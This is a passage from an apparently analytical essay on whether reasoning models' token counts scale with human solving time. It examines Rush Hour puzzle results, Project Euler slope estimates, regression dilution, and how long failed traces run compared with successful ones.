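Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model that can also draw, had the R-squared of 0.99. With each puzzle, it received correct pictures of the parking lot after every move of the solution. Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached about 0.98 after seeing five worked examples with such pictures, one from each level. Gemini 3 had neither kind of help, and its R-squared was 0.68, lower than those of the other models that reasoned only in text.

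The reported fit for Qwen3-VL is slightly inconsistent. The appendix text gives an R-squared of at least 0.98 for both models with pictures, but the plot's caption gives "R=0.98", which would mean an R-squared of about 0.96. The caption probably omits the exponent, and the fit is close to a straight line either way.

Zeller and colleagues show most of the accuracies only in a plot, but they list the figures for some models they trained. After training on 200 Rush Hour puzzles per level, one version of the older Qwen2.5-VL solved 100%, 96.7%, 50%, 26.7% and 10% of the puzzles at Levels 1 to 5. It beat Gemini 3 at Levels 2 and 3 and matched it at higher levels, so Gemini 3 probably solved about a quarter of the Level 4 puzzles and about a tenth of the Level 5 puzzles.

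| | Help with the puzzle | R-squared | Accuracy on Rush Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Correct picture after every move | 0.99 | Not reliably above chance |
| Qwen3-VL | Five worked examples with pictures | about 0.98 | No consistent gain from examples beyond Level 1 |
| Gemini 3 | None | 0.68 | Roughly 25% at Level 4 and 10% at Level 5 |
| People | None | – | Over 60% at Level 5 |

"Chance" here is the probability that six random moves get the red car to the exit at some point, which is a fairly generous baseline. A model that answers with only three moves has fewer opportunities to succeed by luck, and this is the main reason some models scored below chance.

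At Level 5, every model scored at or below chance, so Gemini 3's lead there is weak evidence that it was the strongest model. It solved three of the 30 puzzles, and even if another model had solved none, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). Better evidence is that Gemini 3 generally came first across all five kinds of puzzle. Without examples, Qwen3-VL did not reliably beat chance on Rush Hour even at Level 1.

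### Five points again

Zeller and colleagues don't state how many points each fit uses, but the fits almost certainly use averages for the five levels rather than the 150 single puzzles. An R-squared of 0.99 is hardly possible over single puzzles. Because noise limits R-squared, the token counts would need a reliability of at least 0.99. If the logarithms of the true counts had a standard deviation of 0.5 across puzzles, the count for any one puzzle could vary by only about 5% from run to run. GPT-5 Mini's counts on competition mathematics varied by 38%. Times from at most five people would have to be just as precise as the token counts.

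With five points, an R-squared of 0.68 has a p-value of about 0.09. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.21 to 0.99, so these averages alone aren't enough to show that Gemini 3's token use rises with human time. The interval for Gemini 2.5's correlation is much narrower, from 0.92 to almost 1.

Whether the two fits really differ is less certain than 0.68 and 0.99 make it look. On Fisher's scale, the difference is

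2.99 − 1.17 = 1.82

and its standard error is √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. For Qwen3-VL against Gemini 3, the p-value is 0.14, or 0.26 if the caption's R of 0.98 is right. These calculations treat the fits as independent, although they share the same human times. A test that allowed for this might give smaller p-values, but no test can do much with five points.

The plateau is better evidence about Gemini 3 than its R-squared. The model's average token count did not rise from Level 3 to Level 5, with each average covering 30 puzzles. If token counts within a level have a standard deviation of 40% of the mean, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 10%. The test could then easily miss a rise of 10%, but it would probably detect one of 30%. People kept taking longer from Level 3 to Level 5, and the 30-second limit can only have made that increase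 look smaller.

Zeller and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, don't reason more on puzzles that are spatially more complex. That conclusion is too broad, because it describes Gemini 3 beyond Level 3, but their appendix shows a closer fit for the other models.

### How the prompt could make the line straight

The near-perfect fit for Gemini 2.5 may have little to do with difficulty. The model received one extra picture per move, from one at Level 1 to five at Level 5, with instructions to use them. If it wrote about the same amount on each picture, its token count would rise by the same amount with each level, even if it misread them.

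Human times also have a built-in increase with each level, because the answers take longer to type. A Level 1 answer takes three keystrokes, including Enter, and a Level 5 answer takes 11, so at 0.3 seconds per key, typing alone adds 2.4 seconds. Two quantities that both rise by equal steps always have an R-squared of 1. If people thought for exactly three seconds about every puzzle and a model wrote exactly 300 tokens about every picture, the fit would be perfect even if no puzzle was harder than another for either of them.

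People surely thought longer about the harder puzzles, since they also got more of them wrong. But the fit would be nearly perfect even if their thinking time grew unevenly. The invented human times in the earlier example of Models A and B rise in steps of three or four seconds, and a model that wrote a fixed amount per picture would still have an R-squared of 0.997 with them.

This explanation doesn't work as well for Qwen3-VL. Its prompt contained the same five examples every time and didn't get longer with the level, so the model had to work out for itself that some puzzles need more moves. The examples used one short passage and one picture for each move, and Qwen3-VL may have copied that pattern. It may also have written more because there was more to describe, since the program that generates the puzzles puts up to two cars directly in the red car's path, depending on the level. In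 either case, the model would have responded to a real feature of the puzzle, though not necessarily one that helps to solve it.

Other results suggest that models do track how long a solution has to be. Zeller and colleagues asked some models to draw the parking lot after each move. In a test with no pictures supplied, the image version of Gemini 3 tended to draw more pictures when the solution needed more, and this relationship was closest on the easier levels. Even so, the image version was often less accurate than Gemini 3 reasoning in text alone.

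To help settle the matter, researchers could give Gemini 2.5 extra pictures in which nothing moves. If it then wrote more about puzzles of the same level, the straight line would be largely a product of the prompt. They could also time people up to the first keystroke instead of the last, which would exclude most of the typing time.

### Why more writing doesn't solve the puzzle

To solve a Rush Hour puzzle, a model has to read the position and direction of each car, work out where a moving car will stop, and find a sequence of moves that frees the red car. A mistake in any of these makes the answer wrong without shortening the trace.

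Suppose a model writes 500 tokens for each move and gets each move right 60% of the time. Its token count rises in proportion to the number of moves, from 500 at Level 1 to 2,500 at Level 5. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 8%, because all five moves have to be right at Level 5. A second model that got 95% of its moves right could write the same number of tokens at each level and solve 77% of the Level 5 puzzles. Any R-squared based on token counts would be the same for both models.

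Zeller and colleagues found which part of the task causes the trouble by replacing the picture with text. The text gives the size of the lot, the exit's location, and each car's centre, length, width, angle and direction of movement. In their published example, the red car is centred at 4.51 units across and 9.00 up, and the exit is at the bottom, from 4.01 to 5.01 across. Two other cars are also centred at 4.51 across, one 6.62 up and the other 2.57 up, so both must be in the way and the solution needs at least three moves. Working out where each car stops takes some geometry, because most stand at an angle.

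The text version is far more tedious for a person than the picture, but Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved it about as well as people solved the pictures. This shows that the models can plan well enough for these puzzles, and that most of their failures on the picture version come from reading the picture or tracking changes to it. It doesn't show that they plan as well as people in general, because people had only 30 seconds per puzzle.

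The supplied pictures test more directly whether a model can read images. A model that sees the parking lot after every move doesn't have to plan, because it can compare neighbouring pictures and name the car that moved. The image versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 did better with these pictures than without them, but they still didn't reliably beat chance on Rush Hour. Showing the pictures one at a time made little difference, so the number of images in the prompt probably wasn't the problem. Gemini 2.5 had its R-squared of 0.99 on puzzles whose solutions were in the prompt, but it got most of the harder ones wrong.

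Not every model is equally bad at this. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL gained more from the supplied pictures than the image models did.

A model can also be accurate without reasoning. Zeller and colleagues trained another version of Qwen2.5-VL to output only the list of moves. It solved all 30 puzzles at Level 1 and 23 of 30 at Level 2, but only 7 at Level 3 and none at Level 5. Its token counts could vary only with the length of its answer, so they couldn't reflect effort. On one- and two-move puzzles, training on this kind of picture evidently helped more than a long reasoning trace.

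### Thirteen times the tokens

If the models failed because they stopped too soon, a higher effort setting should help. GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on average at high effort as at low, but its accuracy on Rush Hour hardly changed at any level. Gemini 3 also used many more tokens at high effort for almost no gain. The results were similar on the other four kinds of puzzle.

With 30 puzzles per level, small gains are hard to detect. If a model solves about half the puzzles at a level, the 95% confidence interval extends 18 percentage points either way. Across all 150 puzzles, it extends about 8 points, or 11 for the difference between two settings. The test could therefore have missed a gain of five points, though that would be a small improvement for 13 times the tokens.

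If high effort multiplied every token count by exactly 13 and left accuracy unchanged, R-squared and the log-log slope would stay the same, so token counts would match people's solution times no more closely than before.

Zeller and colleagues also tried letting GPT-5.1 run code, but it mostly cropped and resized the picture, and its accuracy didn't improve. None of the 57 versions of the prompt they tried did better than the original.

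These results make Gemini 3's plateau look less like a fault. If more reasoning doesn't help with a misread picture, a model wastes fewer tokens by writing no more at Level 5 than at Level 3. The plateau could also mean that Gemini 3 doesn't detect the extra difficulty. Across the models, scores below chance came mainly from answers that stopped after too few moves. If Gemini 3 often proposes three moves for a five-move puzzle, it would write about as much as it does at Level 3. Its token counts on the text version could help decide between these explanations. If they kept rising up to Level 5, the picture would be hiding the difficulty.

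### Newer models and easier pictures

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 are about a year old, and newer models read pictures much better, but a large share of their mistakes are still visual. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8%.

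Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning brought "far smaller gains" on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. This matches the result for GPT-5.1 on Rush Hour, although the exam tested models a year newer and its questions need hardly any planning. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that only 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, so pictures cause more than their share of the errors. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

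Mistakes about a car's position or direction can ruin a Rush Hour plan. A model that reads each car correctly 97% of the time will read all six cars in a puzzle correctly only 83% of the time, even before it plans any moves.

The exam somewhat exaggerates how badly models see. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with 97.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

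Models still fail often on harder visual questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks, about two-thirds of all first attempts if every model tried every task. It attributed 53% of the failures to misperceiving something visible in the image, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image only implies, and just 5% to abstract reasoning. If that breakdown is right, longer chains of deduction would fix few of these failures.

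Looking at the picture more often doesn't reliably help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images and let them run code and inspect the images with tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%. The difference in tool calls may partly reflect different habits, since one model may crop an image five times where another reads it once. But Artificial Analysis found that models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length.

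## Do tokens grow in proportion to human time?

The log-log slope b is 1 if a problem that takes people ten times as long also takes a model ten times as many tokens. Two studies from June 2026 estimated this slope, and they seem to disagree. Tokens grew more slowly than human time on mathematical programming problems, but faster than human time on tasks that models can do without visible reasoning.

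### Fifty problems from Project Euler

At a workshop in September 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that AI systems search for proofs less efficiently than people do. A machine tries possibilities faster, but a mathematician is better at ruling out unpromising ones, so the machine should lose its advantage as proofs get longer.

Holmes and Schmitt show how this could produce a power law. Suppose a proof is a string of 6 symbols from an alphabet of 10, so a blind search has 10^6 candidates. If people's intuition cuts the search to the equivalent of 3 symbols, they try 10^3 candidates. If a machine can cut it only to 4 symbols, it tries 10^4. For a proof twice as long, people try 10^6 candidates and the machine tries 10^8. The human search grows by a factor of 1,000 and the machine's by a factor of 10,000, so the exponent b is 4/3. Gowers's suggestion therefore predicts a slope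 above 1.

Holmes and Schmitt tested this on 50 problems that Project Euler published between May 2025 and April 2026. Each asks for a single number, which solvers find with a mix of mathematics and programming. The site's clock starts when a problem is published, not when someone opens it, so a slow time may reflect a late start. Holmes and Schmitt therefore used the geometric mean of only the five fastest times as the human time for each problem.

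The AI attempts came from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. For each problem, Holmes and Schmitt added up the tokens a model generated in all its attempts and divided by the number of correct answers. If four attempts use 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 90,000 tokens and three of them succeed, the result is 60,000 tokens per correct answer, although the average attempt used 45,000. Counting only successful attempts would favor a model that guesses early, because the tokens used in its wrong guesses would be left out.

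Each of the 25 configurations had its own fitted slope. Some configurations were agents, which put a model in a loop of planning, retrying and checking. The slope was below 1 for 20 of the 25, and the whole 90% interval was below 1 for 15. Only one configuration had an interval entirely above 1.

| | Slope b (90% interval) | R-squared | Problems in the fit | Tokens when human time grows tenfold |
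|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.813 (0.61–1.03) | 0.53 | 38 | × 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.722 (0.59–0.88) | 0.56 | 41 | × 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.644 (0.49–0.80) | 0.54 | 47 | × 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 (0.36–0.60) | 0.47 | 46 | × 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.400 (0.15–0.62) | 0.38 | 19 | × 2.5 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 0.932 (0.51–1.22) | 0.38 | 19 | × 8.6 |

GPT-5.4's fitted line gives about 18,000 tokens for a problem that takes the fastest people ten minutes, and about 81,000 for one that takes them 100 minutes. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models may have different slopes.

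All five slopes above 1 belonged to agents. Grok 4 Fast had a slope of 0.505 by itself but between 1.18 and 1.33 in three of its agent versions. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that the token count captures more of the search when a model runs in an agent's loop. Some agents could also submit an answer, learn that it was wrong and try again, so they could eventually solve a problem they would otherwise have failed, using many tokens in the process. People on Project Euler can also resubmit answers, so in this respect the agents are a fairer comparison. But four of the five slopes are based on 16 or 17 problems each, and the fifth on only four.

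### The problems left out of the fit

Each fit includes only the problems the model solved in at least half of its attempts. Without this rule, a single lucky success among many failures could determine a problem's token count. The rule removed only 3 of GPT-5.4's 50 problems, but 22 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28.

Leaving out the failures can flatten the slope. Suppose half of the ten-minute problems need 5,000 tokens and half need 20,000, while half of the 100-minute problems need 50,000 and half need 200,000. The geometric means are 10,000 and 100,000, so b is 1. If the model fails on problems that need more than 100,000 tokens, the only 100-minute problems left in the fit are those that need 50,000. Tokens then appear to grow fivefold instead of tenfold, and b falls to 0.70.

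Holmes and Schmitt checked this by changing the threshold:

| | Solved at least 25% of the time | At least 50% | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.773 | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.752 | 0.644 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.547 | 0.467 | 0.425 |

They conclude that the threshold does not explain why the slopes are below 1, and no threshold they tried raised the slope to 1 for any of these three models. Still, every slope rises as the threshold gets looser, as the selection effect would predict. Part of the rise also comes from counting tokens per correct answer. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs an average of four attempts per correct answer, so its token count is four times that of a single attempt, even if its traces are no longer than usual. The length of a single attempt therefore probably grows even more slowly with human time than the fitted slopes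 suggest.

The threshold can't be lowered to zero, because a model would need infinitely many tokens per correct answer on a problem it never solves. In the same study, success rates fell roughly exponentially with human time, and GPT-5.4's halved with about every four extra hours. If that continued on harder problems, GPT-5.4 would solve about half of four-hour problems but only about one in 60 of those that take people 24 hours. Human time would grow sixfold and attempts per correct answer about thirtyfold, so the slope over that range would be about 1.9 even if each attempt used no more tokens. This is an extrapolation, because only a few of the 50 problems took people more than four hours. But if it holds, Gowers could be right about harder problems even if he is wrong about the ones in the fit.

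In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as coding agents, four times each, on 500 real software problems and counted the tokens from both successful and failed attempts. Experts had estimated whether each problem would take a professional under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or longer. The rank correlation between these time bands and total tokens was only 0.32, and about one in nine problems in the longest band used fewer tokens than the average problem in the shortest band.

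Three bands are too coarse to estimate a slope reliably. Also, most of these tokens were input, because the agent resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds about the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total input. Total tokens could therefore grow faster than human time even if generated tokens did not. Bai and colleagues describe the relationship as "far from linear", but this doesn't contradict the Project Euler slopes, because those count only generated tokens.

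### How noise flattens a slope

Random errors in the human times also make b too small. They spread the points sideways on the plot without changing the token counts, which flattens the fitted line. Random errors in the token counts move points up and down, which adds scatter but doesn't tilt the line on average.

Statisticians call this regression dilution. *Regression dilution bias* gives the size of the effect for a simple straight-line fit:

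fitted slope = reliability × true slope

Reliability here means the reliability of the human times on a logarithmic scale. If it is 0.7 and tokens really grow in proportion to time, the fitted slope will be about 0.7 instead of 1. Adding more problems would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 0.7.

The same problem occurs in other fields. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* discusses whether the body saves energy elsewhere when people exercise more. Some of the evidence for this is a slope below 1, but the article warns that errors in measuring activity could produce such a slope even if the true slope were 1.

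For GPT-5.4's true slope to be 1, the Project Euler times would need a reliability of about 0.64. Random differences between solvers probably don't make the times that unreliable. If they did, averaging over more solvers should raise the slope noticeably, but averaging the fastest five instead of using only the fastest changed it from 0.669 to 0.644 for GPT-5.4, from 0.700 to 0.722 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.450 to 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the fastest 50, GPT-5.4's slope fell to 0.472, but many of those solvers may have started hours or days late.

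Averaging can't remove errors that all five solvers share, and these may be serious. Project Euler (2026) has removed its tables of fastest solvers because the data were "increasingly polluted with cheats and members using genAI". It also found that the fastest times had a "definite bias" for certain types of problem. If AI help affected some problems more or less at random, it would add noise and flatten the slope. If it saved people the most time on the hardest problems, it would narrow the range of human times and make the slope steeper. Some of the "human" times may even depend on how long a model took to answer, which would make the correspondence between tokens and human time look closer than it is.

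A different fitting method can reduce the bias. *Allometric analysis of a morphological anti-predator trait in geographic populations* studied how the body depth of a Japanese carp grows with its length. It rejected ordinary regression because both measurements contain errors. One of the methods it used instead, major-axis regression, assumes that the two variables have equal residual variance, but there is little reason to expect equal variance for token counts and human times.

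The carp study also used instrumental-variable regression, which needs a third measurement related to the first two. For reasoning tokens, the third measurement could be how long a second group of people took on the same problems. The errors in the two groups' times would have to be independent, so the people in both groups couldn't all be relying on the same AI tools.

### Which variable predicts which

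*Think Fast*, the other June 2026 study, looks at the tasks that models can do without visible reasoning. A model that answers straight away has no reasoning tokens to count, so the study counts the tokens used by a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The relationship between human time on these tasks and o3-mini's token use has an R-squared of 0.95 and a slope of 0.85.

That slope can't be compared directly with GPT-5.4's 0.644, because it predicts human time from tokens rather than the reverse. It means ten times the tokens go with about seven times the human time, so tokens grow faster than time.

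In *Think Fast*, the slope of log time on log tokens is 0.85 and R-squared is 0.95, so the slope of log tokens on log time is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. This works because the two slopes multiply to R-squared. Each slope is r times the standard deviation of the predicted variable divided by that of the other variable, so the standard deviations cancel in the product. Inverting the first slope would give 1/0.85, or 1.18, but that is correct only if every point is exactly on the line. Otherwise, swapping the variables gives a different line, because an ordinary regression minimizes the errors in the variable it predicts.

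The difference between 1.12 and 1.18 is small because R-squared is so high. The difference is much larger for GPT-5.4 on Project Euler, where R-squared is 0.541. The usual regression, of tokens on time, gives a slope of 0.644 on the 47 problems, so tokens grow more slowly than human time. Regressing time on tokens instead gives a slope of 0.541/0.644, or 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 in *Think Fast*. Inverting that slope gives 1.19, which would suggest that GPT-5.4's tokens grow faster than human time.

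| | Tokens on time | Time on tokens | Time on tokens, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Project Euler | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.4, Project Euler | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Project Euler | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Think Fast* | 1.12 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

The first and last columns of numbers also show how much noise could matter. The slope of tokens on time would be right if the human times had no random error, and the inverted slope would be right if they caused all the scatter. With independent errors in both measurements, the true b lies between these two slopes, apart from the uncertainty from having few problems. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that range includes 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, b could reach 1 only if all the scatter came from the human times, which is very unlikely because token counts also vary from run to run.

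Random errors therefore can't bring the *Think Fast* slope down to 1, and the direction of the regression explains only part of the disagreement. The studies also compare different things. Each point in a Project Euler fit is one problem, while *Think Fast* summarizes what models can do across many tasks, which hides differences between single problems. This probably helps explain why the R-squared in *Think Fast* is so much higher.

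The tasks differ too. The Project Euler fits exclude problems that a model usually fails even with reasoning, while *Think Fast* is about what models can do without reasoning. The tasks in *Think Fast* are probably much shorter and simpler, so a slope for them might not hold for problems that take skilled programmers an hour.

Finally, the Project Euler slopes use each model's own tokens, while *Think Fast* uses o3-mini's. If o3-mini writes unusually long traces on longer tasks, that would make the *Think Fast* slope steeper. But o3-mini's successor, o4-mini, had a slope of only 0.325 on Project Euler, based on 14 problems, so OpenAI's small reasoning models don't have steep slopes on every set of tasks. The difference in tasks seems a more likely reason the slopes differ. Researchers could test this by running one reasoning model on both sets of problems and fitting the same regression to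 each.

### What a slope below 1 would mean

If GPT-5.4's slope of 0.644 is right, the model uses about 1,800 tokens per minute of human time on a ten-minute problem and about 800 on a 100-minute problem. At a fixed price per token and a fixed hourly wage, its answers get cheaper relative to a person's as problems get longer, at least among the problems it can usually solve.

The slope may have causes other than the model searching more efficiently than people. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that the model may check its work too much on easy problems. A roughly fixed number of extra tokens for checking would flatten the slope, as the 1,200 extra tokens did for the invented Model A. They also note that people may spend much of their time writing and debugging code, which models do quickly. In their example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45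 minutes and programs for 15, so the model is faster overall although it is slower at the mathematics. The MathArena models could also run their code, which adds no tokens.

Even the claim that the model's effort grows more slowly than human time depends on how effort is measured. If the computation per token doubles over the first 10,000 tokens of a trace, as in the earlier example, a single trace of 81,000 tokens takes about 12 times as much computation as one of 18,000, while human time grows tenfold. The slope would then be slightly more than 1 for computation, compared with 0.644 for tokens.

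A slope of exactly 1, like a high R-squared, would not show that a model reasons as people do. A car's fuel use on different routes is roughly proportional to the time it takes to walk them because both depend on distance, even though engines and legs work differently. Researchers who found a correspondence make the same distinction. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* notes that correlations between token counts and response times don't establish that people and models use the same algorithm. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* treats the correspondence as an observation about effort that similar constraints on people and models might explain, not as a claim about mechanism.

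## Tokens spent on failed and successful attempts

People and a model may spend longest on the same problems but still differ within each problem. For example, the slowest people may be the ones who solve it, while the model's longest attempts are the ones that fail. Wang found roughly this pattern on grid puzzles.

### Holding the problem fixed

Suppose that two invented solvers, X and Y, make four attempts at each of three problems, with these average token counts:

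| Human time | Attempts that succeed | X, successes | X, failures | Y, successes | Y, failures | All attempts, X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 of 4 | 1,100 | 700 | 900 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 20 s | 2 of 4 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| 40 s | 1 of 4 | 5,500 | 3,500 | 2,800 | 4,400 | 4,000 |

Both solvers average 100 tokens per second of human time on every problem, so each one's average token count has a correlation of exactly 1 with human time. But on every problem, X uses more tokens when it succeeds and Y uses more when it fails.

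Comparing all of X's successes with all of its failures would hide this. Its successes average about 2,270 tokens and its failures 2,400, because three of the six failures but only one of the six successes are on the hardest problem, where every attempt is long. A regression can remove the effect of difficulty by giving each problem its own constant:

log(tokens) = problem constant + β × success

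Here success is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant accounts for anything that makes all attempts at a problem long, so β measures only differences between attempts at the same problem. β is 0.43 for X, whose successes are about 54% longer than its failures, and −0.41 for Y, whose successes are about 34% shorter. A problem that a solver always gets right or always gets wrong adds no information about β.

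### People and models on the same problems

Wang fitted this regression to data from three of the tasks in the MIT study: the ARC grid puzzles, the intuitive stories and the relational problems. Wang could not use the arithmetic task because the models made almost no mistakes on it. Six open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and both GPT-OSS models, attempted each problem once. On the grid puzzles, the rank correlation between a model's token count and human time was positive but weak, at 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models with enough data.

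With the problem held fixed, and with people and models in separate regressions, successes and failures compare as follows:

| | Human attempts | Model attempts | People's successes | Models' successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 4,091 | 1,637 | 27% longer than failures | 24% shorter than failures |
| Intuitive reasoning | 1,536 | 864 | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 20,052 | 348 | 52% longer | 36% longer |

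All of these differences are statistically significant except the 11% for people on intuitive reasoning (p = .087).

To compare the two groups directly, Wang put them in one regression with an extra term:

log(duration) = problem constant + solver constant + β × success + δ × success × model

Duration is measured in seconds for people and tokens for models, and "model" is 1 for models and 0 for people. The solver constant accounts for the difference in units, and δ is the models' slope minus the human slope. δ was −0.66 on grid puzzles (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50), −0.41 on intuitive reasoning and −0.97 on relational reasoning.

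The largest difference is therefore on the relational problems, where both groups' successes were longer than their failures in the separate fits. The models' slope changes from +0.31 in the separate fit to −0.50 in the joint fit. Wang attributes the change to the shared problem constants, which depend mostly on the human data because the joint fit has about 13,500 human attempts and 348 model attempts. If a problem is ordinary for people but hard for models, its constant mostly misses the models' difficulty, so when models write a lot and fail, the regression attributes the extra length to failure. Each model also made only five to eight errors on these problems. The relational results are thus weak evidence that people and models differ within problems, and the paper's title, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, fits the grid puzzles much better.

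People on the grid puzzles resemble solver X. Across all puzzles, their successes and failures took nearly the same time, because harder puzzles take longer and people get them wrong more often. On the same puzzle, successes took longer than failures, by about 38% on the hardest puzzles and about 14% on the easiest quarter. The larger gap on hard puzzles would make sense if some people give up early on puzzles that look hopeless.

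Records of people's edits to the answer grid support this only in part. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79, so some people stopped early and others worked for a long time without success. Controlling for the number of edits cut the human slope from 0.24 to 0.13. Wang links the edits to engagement with the task, but some edits only draw the answer, and a right answer needs a complete grid, while someone who gives up can submit an unfinished one. The data also don't identify participants, so careful people may be slower and more accurate than hasty ones.

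### Repeated attempts by one model

Each model attempted each problem once, so Wang's regression for models compares different models on the same problem. If R1 solves a puzzle with a short trace and another model fails it with a long one, the puzzle may just be harder for the other model. Finding out whether a model's failures are longer than its own successes requires repeated attempts at the same problem.

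In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, including R1 and both GPT-OSS models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from the values for its individual traces, then correlated the differences. For most models, shorter traces were more often right, and in mathematics this pattern was most consistent on the harder questions. On easier questions the results were mixed, and longer traces sometimes did better. The runs used several temperatures, which may account for some of the variation in length, but the result agrees with Wang's for grid puzzles and intuitive reasoning.

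*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each reasoning trace with the average length of correct answers to the same question. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average and lower for traces that were much shorter or much longer. Accuracy hardly varied with length on questions the model found easy or almost never solved.

### What the long failures contain

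Wang counted phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me reconsider". Failed traces on grid puzzles had 0.43 more of them per 1,000 characters than successful traces, after controlling for length, puzzle and model. On relational problems, the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in failed traces than in successful ones, and the vocabulary was less varied. Neither the phrases nor the repetition reliably distinguished failed traces from successful ones on both tasks.

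A model that backtracks, or returns to earlier steps, may still reach the correct answer. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that wrong traces on AIME problems spent a larger share of their length backtracking, even when it compared traces at the same relative point. But by one of its definitions, 93% to 96% of the correct traces on AIME 2024 also contained backtracking. Backtracking typically began after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones.

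Failed branches, the lines of reasoning a model abandons, seem to contribute to wrong answers. Feng and colleagues took 240 failed traces from R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue. They then repeated the test with the branch removed. Removing the last failed branch raised R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8%. Across both models, removing either the first or the last failed branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 percentage points. A model that backtracks still has the failed branch in its context, where it can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

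### When to stop

Wang explains the difference between people and models with a stopping rule from decision theory. Let V be the expected value of answering now, and κ the cost of one more step of work. The net value of that step is

expected V after the step − V now − κ

Work should continue as long as another minute is expected to gain more points than it takes away. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, the current chance of being right is 40%, and another minute takes away 3 points. If that minute would raise the chance to 45%, it gains 5 points on average, so it's worth continuing. If it would raise the chance only to 42%, it gains 2, so it's better to answer now.

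Under this rule, people can fail quickly because they sensibly judge that more work wouldn't help, or fail after a long time because they reasonably expected it to. Models may write long failed traces because they keep treating further steps as promising when they aren't. They may also have learned to produce features of long answers that training rewarded for other reasons.

A simpler possibility is that κ is close to zero for some models. The reward that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero doesn't depend on length, so another step doesn't lower the reward unless the attempt reaches the length limit. In the example, a solver with κ = 0 should continue even for the two-point gain. The reward would then explain long failures without any misjudgement about progress. If so, models trained with a length penalty should have a smaller difference in length between failed and successful traces. But training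 for reasoning can't be the whole cause, because DeepSeek-V3, which Wang included as a non-reasoning model, also wrote more on the relational problems it got wrong.

Wang proposes testing whether the extra tokens are worthwhile by randomly assigning different token budgets to runs of the same model on the same problem and asking for an answer when the budget runs out. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, using more tokens helps on average, even though some long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, most of the extra tokens are wasted.

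Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran something close to this experiment. They cut off Qwen3-14B's traces at fixed lengths on 500 MMLU-Pro questions and read off the answer the model favoured at that point:

| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Full trace | 76.8% |

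More reasoning helped on these questions, though almost all of the gain came within the first 8,192 tokens. It helped less once the model had reached a wrong answer. In a separate test of such cases, the model ended up right 20% to 30% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 27% to 38% of the time after a long continuation. It kept its original wrong answer in 36% to 56% of the continuations.

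The gain from more tokens also depends on the model. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models fresh attempts at mathematics problems with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The share of problems that Ministral-3 3B reliably solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B's stayed at 10% to 12%. A long failed attempt by Ministral may only mean that it ran out of tokens. Gemma's result resembles GPT-5.1's on Rush Hour, where many more tokens brought almost no gain.

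### Length as a predictor of success

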